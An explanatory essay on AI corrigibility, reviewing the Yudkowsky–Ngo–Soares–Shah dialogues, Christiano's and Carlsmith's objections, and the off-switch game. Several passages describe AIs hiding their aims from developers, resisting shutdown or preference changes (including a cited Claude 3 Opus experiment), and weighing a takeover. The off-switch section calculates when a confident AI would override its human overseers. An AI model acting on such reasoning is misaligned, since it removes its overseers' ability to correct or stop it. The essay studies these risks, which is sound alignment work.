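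Yudkowsky also argued that the world is so complicated that even a simple goal requires complicated behaviour. A hunter-gatherer who wants to eat can work out what to do in each new place, but a book of regulations that did equally well would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you see this, do that". He thought people give rules to bureaucrats because they don't trust them to reason honestly about a goal. Ngo agreed with all this but said he had meant high-level goals. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't refute Ngo's point, because an AI that aims to do what it is told can plan just as flexibly as one that aims to make paperclips. They agreed to come back to why Yudkowsky found obedience less natural, but three days later Ngo suggested starting with something else, and they didn't finish the comparison in that session.

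Yudkowsky also said that it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. Designing nanomachines and manipulating people seem much less alike, but he thought a general ability to solve problems would cover both. Our ancestors benefited from chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the brains that resulted were eventually able to build nuclear reactors, which had been of no use to those ancestors. He expected AI training to produce similarly general abilities because a difficult problem contains many smaller ones, and a search for solutions will often find a few general methods that work on all of them before it finds a separate method for each.

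On this view, an AI that has learned to get around a failed reaction or a contaminated sample has learned something that also works on a suspicious supervisor. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces parts of the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they argue that the kind of thinking that finds a clever solution to a technical problem also finds ways around the programmers' constraints. They accept that developers could try to carve out special situations in which the AI suspends some of its problem-solving because the programmers want to correct it, but they describe this approach as fragile. They warn that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil at least one of the two.

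The car analogy supports only part of this argument, because it concerns what a system can do. Yudkowsky said that a system that can drive blue cars may never drive one, although "you sure are playing with that fire". He also suggested asking for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Similarly, a corrigible AI might know perfectly well how to disable its off switch and still leave it alone. The analogy is a good reason not to rely on an AI being unable to resist, but whether it would choose to resist depends on what training has made it aim for.

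An anonymous guest in the interventions chat expected developers to notice such a problem early. The guest argued that a system would hardly seem useful on complex tasks if its makers had fixed only the surface faults, and that there would be signs before it turned on them. Yudkowsky answered that concealment is also useful for almost any goal, so a smart enough AI would hide what it was doing. He added that developers couldn't wait to correct the AI until it was capable enough to be dangerous, because nobody can label an output as bad after it has killed them. This reply is strong if an AI learns to deceive its makers reliably before they catch it trying. The guest's expectation is more reasonable if the AI's abilities grow gradually and its first attempts at deception are clumsy.

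### A sharper definition of "anti-natural"

Yudkowsky had used the word "anti-natural" since at least 2018 without defining it precisely. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, later offered a definition. He observed that some ways of thinking, such as keeping track of scarce resources and bottlenecks, help with almost everything. Any process that selects for competence will tend to select for these habits, and a mind that only thinks locally goes against them. Under Harms's definition, a goal is anti-natural if a mind must learn to think against such habits to pursue it. He thought known methods could train a mind to pursue such a goal, though with more difficulty, and that the goal might break if training put too much weight on competence. As far as Harms knew, Soares used the term in this sense, but Harms did not claim to speak for Soares or Yudkowsky.

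Under this definition, an anti-natural goal does not have to be complicated or strange. An AI that wanted only to switch itself off would have a very simple goal, but that goal would conflict with the habit of staying switched on to get things done. Harms gave another example, in which an electromagnetic pulse is about to destroy an AI's circuits. Even a corrigible AI should take shelter, but in learning to do so, it may pick up a general habit of protecting itself from outside interference, including from programmers who want to alter it. It needs to keep the habit but make an exception for the programmers.

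If Harms is right, experiments should be able to detect this pressure. Researchers could train an AI both to accept correction and to have some harmless habit, such as writing in Welsh, and then make it more capable. If it stopped accepting correction sooner than it gave up Welsh, something about competence would be working against corrigibility in particular. Harms thought the effect should appear well before an AI could plan at an advanced level or fully understand its own situation. When he wrote, he knew of no published demonstration.

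### "By default", not "impossible"

Yudkowsky repeatedly corrected Ngo's summaries to make his claims less absolute. When Ngo wrote that it would be very hard to confine a general search to safe plans, Yudkowsky replied that he did not currently see how to do it. Ngo also summarized him as saying that no training regime would lead an AI to spend 99 percent of its time on a problem and 1 percent on manipulating people. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the regimes developers would come up with first, in the short time before someone else destroyed the world. He added elsewhere that even the 1 percent would be lethal if the AI was designing nanomachines and spent that time working out how to kill its operators. He was puzzled that people took him for a fatalist, because he thought survival depended on what people did.

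Yudkowsky gave the history of neural networks as his reason for keeping an open mind. Each unit in a network applies a simple mathematical function to its inputs. For decades researchers used a smooth curve called the sigmoid. Then they found that the ReLU, which just replaces negative numbers with zero, works better. Yudkowsky thought there might be an equally simple trick for making an AI corrigible, but he expected people to run out of time before they found it. He thought AI would probably spend less than five years at a roughly human level before someone could scale it up to a lethal level, though he said he was less sure of this than of some of his other views.

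Both men also described the kind of mind they thought nobody knew how to build. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs nanotechnology the way a beaver builds dams, with many specialized skills but no general ability to learn. When asked, in effect, whether someone could make an AI that was good at nanotechnology without also being good at manipulating people, he said, "Perhaps, but not by default". Soares wrote that a designer who really understood minds could make one whose plans always failed in one particular respect. An AI that planned well except when trying to keep people from switching it off would fit that description.

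MIRI's claim is about what happens by default, so it would be weakened if ordinary training kept producing AI that accepts shutdown, even as the AI became more capable. Evidence for the claim must also concern the default. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, and notes that informed people had expected this since the 2000s. The experiment shows that a model can acquire preferences and act to protect them. It is weaker evidence that developers who train against such behaviour will fail, or that they will find it harder as models improve.

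### Is an operator just another obstacle?

The weakest step in the argument is the one from correcting for obstacles to resisting the people in charge. A car's navigation system finds a new route after every wrong turn or closed road, but if the driver enters a new destination, it plans a route there instead. Its designers didn't have to make it worse at finding routes to allow this.

The time machine suggests how Yudkowsky could answer this. A navigation system has no model of its driver, so it can't predict that a driver reaching for the screen makes it less likely to arrive at the current destination. A more powerful planner could. Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI would not sort its outputs into ones that solve the problem and ones that manipulate the people nearby, since both are just physical actions with results. People distinguish a closed road from a driver's change of mind, though the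 distinction isn't part of the world itself, and the question is whether an AI could learn to do the same.

Christiano made a related objection in 2023, in the discussion of Soares's post on wanting. A system may be very good at working out which action would produce the most of some result X without wanting X in any lasting sense, and it may apply the same skill to Y if someone asks about Y instead. If wanting X only means suggesting good ways to get X when prompted, including ways around obstacles, then people can control what the system wants by changing the prompt. Christiano thought most of the argument's force came from switching between this harmless meaning of "want" and one in which an AI would undermine its makers' tests and safety measures, which he said "seems like a sleight of hand".

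Another participant brought up Soares's point about the biologist, that a long project needs a reasoner that keeps thinking as results come in. Christiano did not see why this made a difference, because people could ask the system for the best next action each time something changed. One commenter suggested training for this by having a person rate each hour of the AI's work on a six-month project by how useful it seemed for the final goal. The AI would then be more likely to aim for good ratings than for a particular state of the world six months later. The commenter accepted that it might also be less effective, and thought it unclear how much. Someone closer to Soares's position replied that whether an AI wants things is a separate question from whether people can see and control what it wants. This commenter thought people would be fairly well placed if they could keep an AI's visible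 reasoning faithful to its real reasoning up to human level and beyond.

Christiano's objection shows that the argument is logically invalid, because skill at getting around obstacles does not imply a fixed target. But he did not claim that trained AI would be safe. He expected that a system that had learned to get high reward in many situations would be especially likely to want reward, or something that usually comes with it. Its operators would not have chosen that target and could not replace it by changing the prompt. An operator who could shut down such a system would be an obstacle to its getting what it wanted.

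MIRI later replied that its researchers had been looking for an AI with a changeable target all along. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes the off switch as only a concrete example of the more general problem of building an AI that observes one more yes-or-no answer from people and adjusts its preferences to fit. Such an AI might remove the mechanism that adjusts its preferences, or manipulate people into giving answers that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict where all the adjustments would end up, adopt those final preferences immediately, and ignore people who told it that they had made a mistake.

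The same material gives the example of an AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible. Even if it doesn't care about keeping that goal for its own sake, it has a reason to protect it, because there will be more cubes if there are agents who want cubes, and it is one of those agents. This is persuasive for an AI that already cares about how the future turns out. A system that answers each request and has no preference about which request comes next would lack that reason. The argument from planning does not show that such a system is impossible, or that it could not do difficult work. Yudkowsky and Soares expected that training for the kind of work they had in mind would produce something more like the cube maximizer.

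Soares had already guessed in his laser notes that Ngo might find all this plausible without sharing his conclusion. He imagined Ngo replying that if lasers were so dangerous, people should save the world without them.

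## What did Ngo grant, and what did he dispute?

Much of what Ngo said fits Soares's guess. He and Yudkowsky agreed on several points in their September dialogue. Ngo began by saying that it seemed very difficult to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He accepted that the world is too complicated for fixed rules to replace reasoning about results, and that a system has to do consequentialist reasoning to work out how to reach a goal. He also agreed that "in the limit of advanced capabilities" people must reason mainly from the work an AI does, because they can't say much about how it does it.

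But Ngo was interested in systems just capable enough to make plans and do research that humans can't. He doubted that he could infer much about them from conclusions about the limit.

### Is obedience a stranger goal than paperclips?

Ngo first claimed that something like deontology, which judges actions by rules instead of by their results, is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. By the end of that session he had apologized for the claim as far too general. He had meant it to find out which kinds of thinking Yudkowsky considered natural, and he still asked the narrower question of why a high-level goal like obedience should be harder to train than a goal like making paperclips. He didn't expect trained obedience to be perfect, since people often act against their survival instinct too, but he called a constraint as strong as that instinct "a pretty good starting point".

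When Yudkowsky replied that hard training produces things that merely correlate with the target, Ngo asked which of these worried him. People usually discussed an AI that does whatever will earn a high rating instead of what the person wants. Yudkowsky didn't choose between this case and the general problem. He said that training an AI to pursue paperclips would be much easier than training it to obey, even if developers could "magically" instill exactly the desire they had in mind. This claim is much stronger, and he needed it if obedience was to be a special case. His comparison between a hunter-gatherer and a book of regulations doesn't establish it. Soares's laser analogy comes closer to an argument, but it describes a planner that already aims at something other than obedience.

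Jaan Tallinn, who was following the exchange, suggested another reason to want rule-following agents. People prefer others to follow rules because that makes them easier to predict and trust, and they accept some loss of competence in return. Ngo agreed. If Tallinn is right, an obedient AI could be less effective than a ruthless one and still be worth building. How much competence its makers could give up would depend on how hard the job was and who else was close to building an AGI.

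### A planner for situations that do not exist

Ngo next objected that the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes what the eyes see, recognizes objects without choosing them for their consequences. He asked why a planning system couldn't be similarly non-consequentialist about the plans it outputs. Yudkowsky said this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path to an outcome and selecting plans by where they lead is consequentialist.

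Ngo then tried to separate the reasoning from the pursuit of a goal. He described a hypothetical system that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. The situation could be fictional. For example, someone might ask how a hospital in an invented town could shorten its waiting list. The system might write a plan in which the hospital's staff never reach the off switch, yet it would have no reason to protect its own. In his written summary, Ngo defined consequentialism as problem-solving skills plus the use of those skills to choose actions that achieve goals, and his hypothetical planner had only the skills.

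Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing here. Yudkowsky accepted that such a system was a coherent thing to try to build, and that it might be noticeably less dangerous "on the margins" because it was not optimizing the real world. But he doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about hypothetical problems. He also thought that an output that would kill its readers or corrupt their minds in the imagined situation might do the same to its real readers. Above all, he said the dangerous system was "only one line of outer shell command away", because anyone could describe the real world to the planner and call it hypothetical, without changing the planner's internals.

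Soares pointed out that many readers would still see a difference, because the planner describes plans while the dangerous system carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a difference but thought a system so close to the dangerous one was likely to share many of its dangers.

His reply shows that careless people could easily misuse the planner, but not that the planner would resist its makers, since somebody else has to write the extra line. That difference matters a good deal for corrigibility. But a pivotal act needs a plan for the real world, so the makers would eventually have to write the line themselves and follow a plan they couldn't fully check. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having people retype an AI's DNA sequences into an email instead of letting the AI send them straight to a laboratory. In November, commenting on Shah's summary in Shah and Yudkowsky, he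 said that having humans execute the plans was no significant improvement if the plans were powerful enough to save the world, and that an AI whose plans were too weak for that was strategically no different from a rock.

### Ninety-nine percent of the effort

Ngo made a more modest proposal, in which training would let through only the broad outline of an AI's plans. He thought a plan could have a part that works with the people carrying it out and a part that works against them. He accepted that the parts did not differ in kind and that nobody could cleanly separate them, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a Good Part and a Bad Part and hoping to keep only the good one.

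This was the idea behind his split of an AI's time into 99 percent for the problem and 1 percent for manipulating people. The AI would not need to recognize these categories. He said that moving around and thinking are not fundamentally different kinds of action for humans either, yet evolution produced a significant split between them.

Yudkowsky considered even 1 percent lethal in a system designing nanomachines. He said the share would have to be so small that the AI never finished the thought that a certain action would kill its operators. He was right about the figure, since 1 percent of a year is more than three and a half days, and a fast system could plan a great deal in that time. But his standard equates thinking of an attack with wanting to carry it out. A bank's head of security may spend much of each day thinking about how to rob the bank without wanting to do it. Ngo's proposal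 was still vulnerable because he described how the AI would divide its time but not what would stop it from using the results.

He also suggested estimating the risk by asking how much extra reward the AI would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at nanoengineering. If modelling humans added little reward by comparison, training would do little to encourage it. Yudkowsky replied that evolution never rewarded humans for building nuclear power plants, but they built them anyway. Ngo attributed this to what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes carry very little of what parents know, so each human has to learn about the world from scratch, and evolution therefore favoured general learners. A neural network doesn't start again every generation. Yudkowsky had already agreed that the bottleneck made humans better at unfamiliar tasks. He also expected a theorem prover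 trained without anything like it to be slower to generalize to taking over the world. These concessions weaken the analogy between evolution and AI training, though Yudkowsky thought any profitable or world-saving task would be much more dangerous than proving theorems.

### How human would an early AGI be?

Humans often fall short of the ideal planner, and Ngo expected the first superhuman AIs to as well. People from different times and cultures vary greatly in their goals, reasoning styles, moral rules and readiness to conform. Ngo did not expect AIs to share humans' quirks, but he thought developers could push them away from the ideal during training.

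Ngo gave the example of an agent trained to run scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It becomes very good at them, but after a week or a month it forgets what it is doing, because it never needed long-term memory during training. Yudkowsky included limits of this kind among the obvious precautions for a pivotal act, though he didn't think all of them together would make it safe. He also mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model which, as he remembered it, was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold jump. A hundredfold jump would surprise him a little, but he assumed it would happen eventually. An AI might therefore overcome such a limit without being trained to.

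Yudkowsky answered that humans are "broken things", and that anyone who hopes for the same quirks in an AI may be out of luck. He also thought the quirks already begin to fade among the cleverest people, and gave the example of John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop the theory of utility functions. Ngo replied that if minds of roughly human ability have so many odd features, the deviations he himself had described were more likely than Yudkowsky supposed. In the public comments that November, Ngo called the appeal to von Neumann one of the weakest parts of the argument and regretted not having pursued it. The example is weak evidence, because von Neumann could have understood utility functions without acting according to one.

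Yudkowsky's better reply, which did not depend on von Neumann, was that a pivotal act required an AI noticeably better than any human at nanoengineering. If human ability were enough, he would be gathering the smartest people alive to do it. On this view, an only slightly superhuman AI might well be quirky and manageable, but too weak to carry out a pivotal act.

### Too much trust in one idea

Near the end of their second session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction", and that Yudkowsky had made a similar mistake before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance, Yudkowsky put a lot of weight on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and so gets better at improving itself further. In the following decade, neural networks became much more capable without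 it.

The two took this up in their next conversation, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains* (2021). Ngo agreed that a large amount of consequentialism would be very dangerous, but he questioned how much anyone could predict from this one idea about the period before AIs reached that point.

Yudkowsky said his theory of self-improvement was still correct about what a sufficiently smart AGI would do once people lost control of it. He said something more boring had happened first, when researchers made real progress by using 10,000 specialized chips on a problem. He compared his theory to a company's ideas about how to serve a million users, which may have been perfectly good even if the company failed because it couldn't hire enough programmers.

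Ngo replied that a forecast based on one abstraction also assumes that nothing else will make the abstraction much less relevant. He argued that someone told in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident in the importance of self-improvement, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky agreed that it was important to state such assumptions explicitly. But he thought his talk of unexpected "miracles" already allowed for surprises, and he saw no reason to expect one where it would help. Ngo's point is a good reason to be less confident in the forecast, but not to expect that the next surprise will make AI easier to correct, since it could just as well make correction harder.

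Ngo then asked what expected utility theory had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky said it predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. He also gave the Apollo program as an example, because evolution had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they went to the moon. Ngo was unimpressed because everyone already knew these things. He thought people easily overrate a theory that fits the facts they have, and that falsifiable predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

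Yudkowsky answered that there were only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans. In his view, one could either reason carefully about effects that people had already seen or use some other theory without admitting it. He said he already held his conclusions less firmly than a result in thermodynamics. He also complained that people made this demand selectively. Ngo had cited an essay by Christiano arguing that AI would take off gradually, and Yudkowsky said that much of the essay explained why its theories shouldn't have to fit even the known facts about human evolution.

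The argument continued in the public comments, parts of which appear in Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought Ngo was treating two different kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity made a bold prediction that led astronomers to Neptune, but nobody rejects probability theory for not making predictions like that. For an idea like probability theory, Yudkowsky thought the proper question was how anyone knows that the real thing comes close to the abstraction.

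Ngo wanted to settle whether the abstraction made sense. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, Ngo had no way to check, much as if the investor George Soros had told him that it followed from Soros's theory of reflexivity. The best remedy would be a full explanation of the concept, but Yudkowsky had said he didn't know how to give one. Ngo's second choice was predictions, as a way of distinguishing "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors". He was comfortable applying calculus to the planets, because everyone can see exactly how the mathematics fits. He was more cautious about calling changes in human culture "evolution", because it is easy to use the word without applying the theory.

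Ngo's request was reasonable, and one commenter partly met it with a prediction about bacteria. A cell can often turn substance A into substance B and B back into A, and utility theory predicts that it will not waste energy by running both reactions at once. More generally, it should be possible at any moment to assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. If a cell seemed to break this rule, biologists should be able to find some hidden use for the apparent waste, and failing to find one would count heavily against the theory. The commenter had not seen any experimental results on this. Ngo called the prediction a very useful example and said that gathering more would be one of the most promising ways to make progress. The prediction is precise, but it concerns wasted resources, and an AI could avoid waste just as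 well while letting people switch it off.

In a later log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3's ability to memorize shallow patterns was evidence for Christiano's view of AI over Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky said it was some evidence for Dario Amodei's outlook, which he thought was close to Christiano's, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction of it. Ngo had wanted to judge Yudkowsky by the same standard of advance prediction.

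### How strong a planner does the job need?

In his notes of 12 September, Soares wrote that he suspected most of the disagreement was about how far people could get with weaker plans. He thought the AI of the time worked by memorizing "zillions of shallow patterns" and would neither save the world nor destroy it. He expected a sudden change once systems could make deep plans, with the serious difficulties of alignment beginning only then, so he spent almost none of his effort on aligning shallow systems. He acknowledged that GPT had surprised him and that he might be surprised again. He suspected that others thought the sudden change was unlikely.

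Ngo's corrections to Shah's summary, printed in Shah and Yudkowsky, support this diagnosis. He disliked the term "narrow AI" because he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, which could include a general AI that only answers questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too, and that not every general intelligence can destroy the world. He also rejected the summary's argument that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it because humans would only carry out the good plans. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems in ways that could destroy it.

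Ngo expected AI to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before it became strongly superhuman at seeking power. In that time, he thought, it could do alignment research to help make later systems safe. He argued that evolution had shaped human brains very little for science and a great deal for competing with other humans, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was literally true in a broad sense, but he thought that anyone who didn't see what the two abilities had in common would overestimate the gap.

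He also considered alignment research one of the worst jobs to give an AI. It seemed to him to require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail, which he thought more dangerous than designing nanomachines. He thought even ordinary science was riskier than proving theorems, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments to test them. He would have been willing to rely on a system like AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, if designing nanomachines required no new kind of thinking, but he did not believe the two tasks were that similar.

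Ngo mentioned other possible pivotal acts. AI might monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing ahead. Or it might help produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to make world leaders slow down. Yudkowsky thought that no politically feasible monitoring would be enough, and that sufficiently compelling arguments amounted to superhuman manipulation. The second reply overlooks that researchers could show officials a dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without manipulating anyone, although this might not persuade them.

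In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked for a concrete limit, and Yudkowsky gave the task of making two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and putting them on a plate. He didn't think anyone could get an AI to build the nanotechnology or biotechnology for this without the world ending. He said the real threshold was something like inventing a whole field of engineering where fully detailed simulations take too much computation to run in large numbers. He thought there might be a safe way to do it with shallower systems, but he expected a dangerous planner to get there first. Ngo called this a reasonable bar.

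Soares inferred that much of Ngo's hope rested on the range of capability between shallow systems and dangerous planners, where people could practise alignment and perhaps even save the world. Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to pass through this range slowly, but he said that he would have no right to "yell at reality" if it did. In a note added in November, he wrote that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which AI could dramatically raise economic output and was being used to do so. He knew of no single principle that ruled this out. The central reply, that weak systems would be safe but useless, was therefore partly a forecast about timing. Ngo ended the session understanding Yudkowsky's views better but had not changed his mind much. He expected to move closer to those views after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way.

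### Carlsmith's case for intermediate AI

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* made a more detailed case for relying on AIs of intermediate ability. It responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would leave almost nothing that humans value. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic but wrote only for himself, and he thanked Soares for extensive discussion of some of the issues.

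Carlsmith accepted, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimization for even slightly wrong long-term goals would be disastrous. But he thought developers only needed AIs that follow instructions safely and are capable enough to do much of the work of making the next generation safe, not AIs with long-term goals that are safe to optimize extremely hard. This is close to what Ngo had hoped for from AI alignment research.

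Carlsmith explained an AI's decision to seize power as a balance of motives. The AI may want the power, but it may also be fairly content with what it can get by permitted means, dislike what a takeover would involve, or fear the consequences of failing. He thought the book moved too quickly from an AI that has some ambition to one that acts on it, as if taking over had no downside for the AI. That might be true of a superintelligence with countless easy routes to power, but an intermediate system with only a few risky routes might hold back even if its aversion to them was fairly modest. This account improves on Ngo's 99 percent proposal because it describes what would stop an AI from acting on a dangerous thought.

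The source of ambition Carlsmith took most seriously was that companies will want AIs that pursue results over long periods. He replied that a business needs results within years and has little use for an AI that tries to optimize distant galaxies forever. Short-sighted AIs could do a lot of monitoring and alignment research. Others could pursue a long-term result simply because someone had told them to. An AI of this second kind would check whether each possible action follows its instructions. It would obey an order to shut down, whereas an AI that tried to maximize its total obedience over time would have a reason to resist, since it could follow no instructions afterwards. This distinction gave Ngo's question about obedience a clearer answer than it got in 2021.

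An agent like this can look incoherent, because at every moment it cares about what it is doing then. Carlsmith answered that its preferences can still be consistent at any given time. If changes over time do put it at a disadvantage, the disadvantage has to be large before training will select strongly against them. He noted that charisma and energy seem to matter much more to success in the world than immunity to cleverly designed bets.

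Carlsmith did not think this made corrigibility easy. An AI told to make money without breaking the law would make more if it broke the law and got away with it, so it has a reason to look for harmful actions that the rule doesn't cover. If its makers give the rule too little weight, the AI will override it, and if they give it too much, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith also considered whether corrigibility is "anti-natural" because advanced minds strongly tend to pursue their own ends. He thought this mostly restated the worry about instrumental convergence, but he found it a useful picture of why the problem might persist.

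He also argued that an AI's motives can be strange without being dangerous. An image classifier can recognize cats in unfamiliar photographs even though it doesn't process them as a human would. It would need a much more accurate concept of a cat to produce the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith thought that refusing forbidden actions was more like recognizing cats. He had seen arguments that small errors in a long-term goal lead to disaster, but no similar argument that small errors in corrigible motives lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

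Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith quotes this argument from the book's online resources. He replied that developers might be able to raise an AI's abilities only while it had no opportunity to go rogue, and then test it thoroughly before giving it important work. He also quotes a comment by Yudkowsky that the book's argument doesn't depend on an AI's values being only slightly wrong. Yudkowsky expected goals that looked roughly right in training but that, when maximized outside it, would lead to something very far from what the developers had hoped for. This is a fair answer to the charge that he demands perfect values, but it still describes an AI that seeks a maximum, and Carlsmith proposed not relying on such an AI.

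A reader of the essay returned to the 2021 argument that a planner will treat an order to stop as an obstacle. If so, the AI's rules would always have to restrain a planner that was working against them. The reader said that the original purpose of corrigibility was to avoid this conflict. Carlsmith had already accepted that the tension was real, but he thought developers had a much better chance of managing it in AIs of intermediate ability. He called it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than humans, and wanted the intermediate systems to help find a better method before anyone built a superintelligence. His plan, like Ngo's, therefore needs a period in which AI is strong enough to do this research but still has few ways to escape human control.

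## Does an AI that is unsure of its goal show that deference and good planning are compatible?

Shah thought that Ngo's proposals for limited planners might help, but he mainly hoped to aim consequentialist reasoning at good ends, which did not depend on keeping AI weak. He broadly agreed with Yudkowsky that high-impact work requires such reasoning. On 6 November 2021, early in *Shah and Yudkowsky*, he gave an example of an AI that maximizes expected utility and still accepts correction, at least for a while. If the example worked, it would show that corrigibility is not contrary to good planning in general.

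His example was CIRL, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2016 as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on how well the human's goal is met, but only the human knows the goal. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each goal the human might have, and with assumptions about how a person with each goal would behave. It updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, because a misunderstanding lowers the reward they share.

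### The off-switch game

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this idea to shutdown. In their off-switch game, the robot can carry out an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the hospital's AI is considering moving half the waiting list to a clinic in the next town. The move is worth +10 if it serves the staff's real goal and −10 if it doesn't, and being switched off is worth 0. The AI thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the move is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2. If the staff know whether the move is good and will switch the AI off if it isn't, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the AI leaves the off switch alone.

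Soares and colleagues had needed a correction term to stop their agent from caring about its switch. This AI doesn't need one, because a press tells it something it wants to know. It also has no reason to mislead the staff, since their decision would then tell it less. The general result is short. If *U* is the unknown value of the action and the human presses the switch exactly when *U* is negative, then

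E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of letting the human decide, and the right side is the best the AI can do by deciding alone. If the human never makes a mistake, the AI does at least as well by deferring as by deciding alone.

Real people do make mistakes. Let *p* be the AI's probability that the action is good, and *e* the chance that the human makes the wrong decision about it. With the same payoffs, acting is worth 10 × (2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10 × (*p* − *e*). Deferring is better than acting only if 1 − *p* is greater than *e*, that is, if the AI is more likely to be wrong than the human.

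| AI's confidence that the action is good | Chance that the human errs | Act immediately | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 5% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 0% | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 5% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

In the last case, the AI overrides the human, and would do so even after hearing the human object. By Bayes's rule, an objection from someone who errs 5 percent of the time lowers the AI's confidence from 99 percent to about 84 percent. Going ahead still has an expected value of 6.8, while stopping has a value of zero. If the AI had been only 60 percent confident, the same objection would have lowered its confidence to 7 percent, and it would have stopped.

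### What happens when the AI has learned enough

The AI in the game defers because people know something it doesn't, so its reason to defer gets weaker as it learns. An AI that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it expects to learn from humans. Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference.

The AI may stop deferring sooner than the table suggests, because letting people decide is only one way to learn from them. It could also read their records, run experiments on them, or scan their brains, as in Soares's example. A commenter on the post *Simplifying Corrigibility* said that obedience would remain natural only if the AI believed that the humans were more correct than it could ever become, even after it had gathered all the available evidence. Correctness would also have to be judged by the goal as the AI's design defines it,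 which may not be the goal the humans have.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the makers of the hospital's AI allowed for only two possible goals, a short list and a short average wait. The staff actually want sick people to get treated, but the AI gives that goal a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. When patients give up and leave, both the list and the average wait get shorter. The staff protest, but the AI treats their protest as a mistake because the departures serve both of the goals it considers possible. It can become 99 percent confident in one of those goals even though neither is what the staff want.

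If the AI's confidence is justified, everyone gains when it overrides the staff, because by the staff's own goal overriding them is worth 9.8 and letting them decide is worth 9.4. If the action is actually bad, overriding them loses 10, whereas letting them decide would have lost only 0.5 on average. The AI does the same calculation in both cases and has no way to tell when the action is bad.

### Is CIRL a counterexample?

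Shah knew about this problem when he brought up CIRL. He agreed that the AI would eventually stop seeking information from people and accepting their corrections, but he saw no reason why it wouldn't have learned to do what they wanted by then. He knew that the prior or the assumptions about human behaviour could be wrong, but he thought this was a different worry from anti-naturality. He also agreed that a CIRL agent would not let people shut it down, which he called a reason to be much more careful about such errors.

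Yudkowsky replied that CIRL fails as a counterexample whether the prior is right or wrong. Suppose somebody found a prior that leads, after enough observation, to what he calls coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better, and could make a powerful AI pursue the result. They would then be "home free". The AI would become superintelligent and do good. It would ignore anyone who said no, but this would be fine, so it would not need to be corrigible. If the prior is wrong, the AI ends up with a wrong goal and resists correction. Yudkowsky said that nobody knew a prior of the right kind or was going to find one.

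Shah pointed out that an AI wouldn't start as a superintelligence. It would first spend a lot of time asking people the most useful questions about their preferences, and it would take great care over anything irreversible. Yudkowsky added that it would also be making itself smarter as fast as possible. He said he would do the same if he woke up in an alien world, even though he was not corrigible. Shah thought the motives were different, because Yudkowsky would be trying not to get killed, whereas a CIRL agent wants to help the human. Yudkowsky answered that the agent wants to carry out the true utility function, whatever that turns out to be, and asks questions because what humans do is evidence about that function. Shah agreed that this description was more accurate.

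Yudkowsky then described how such an agent's interests could diverge from those of the people around it. A weak CIRL agent will grab the hand of someone about to fall off a cliff, because early evidence suggests that the true utility function ranks this above letting the person fall. He compared this to humans eating healthily in an environment without ice cream. Once the agent has more options, it may find something that scores far higher than any living human's safety. Even before that, if it can reflect on its situation, it may work out that its long-term interests differ from those of its makers. He expected this of any CIRL agent that people could actually build, because its updating would almost certainly not end at the right goal.

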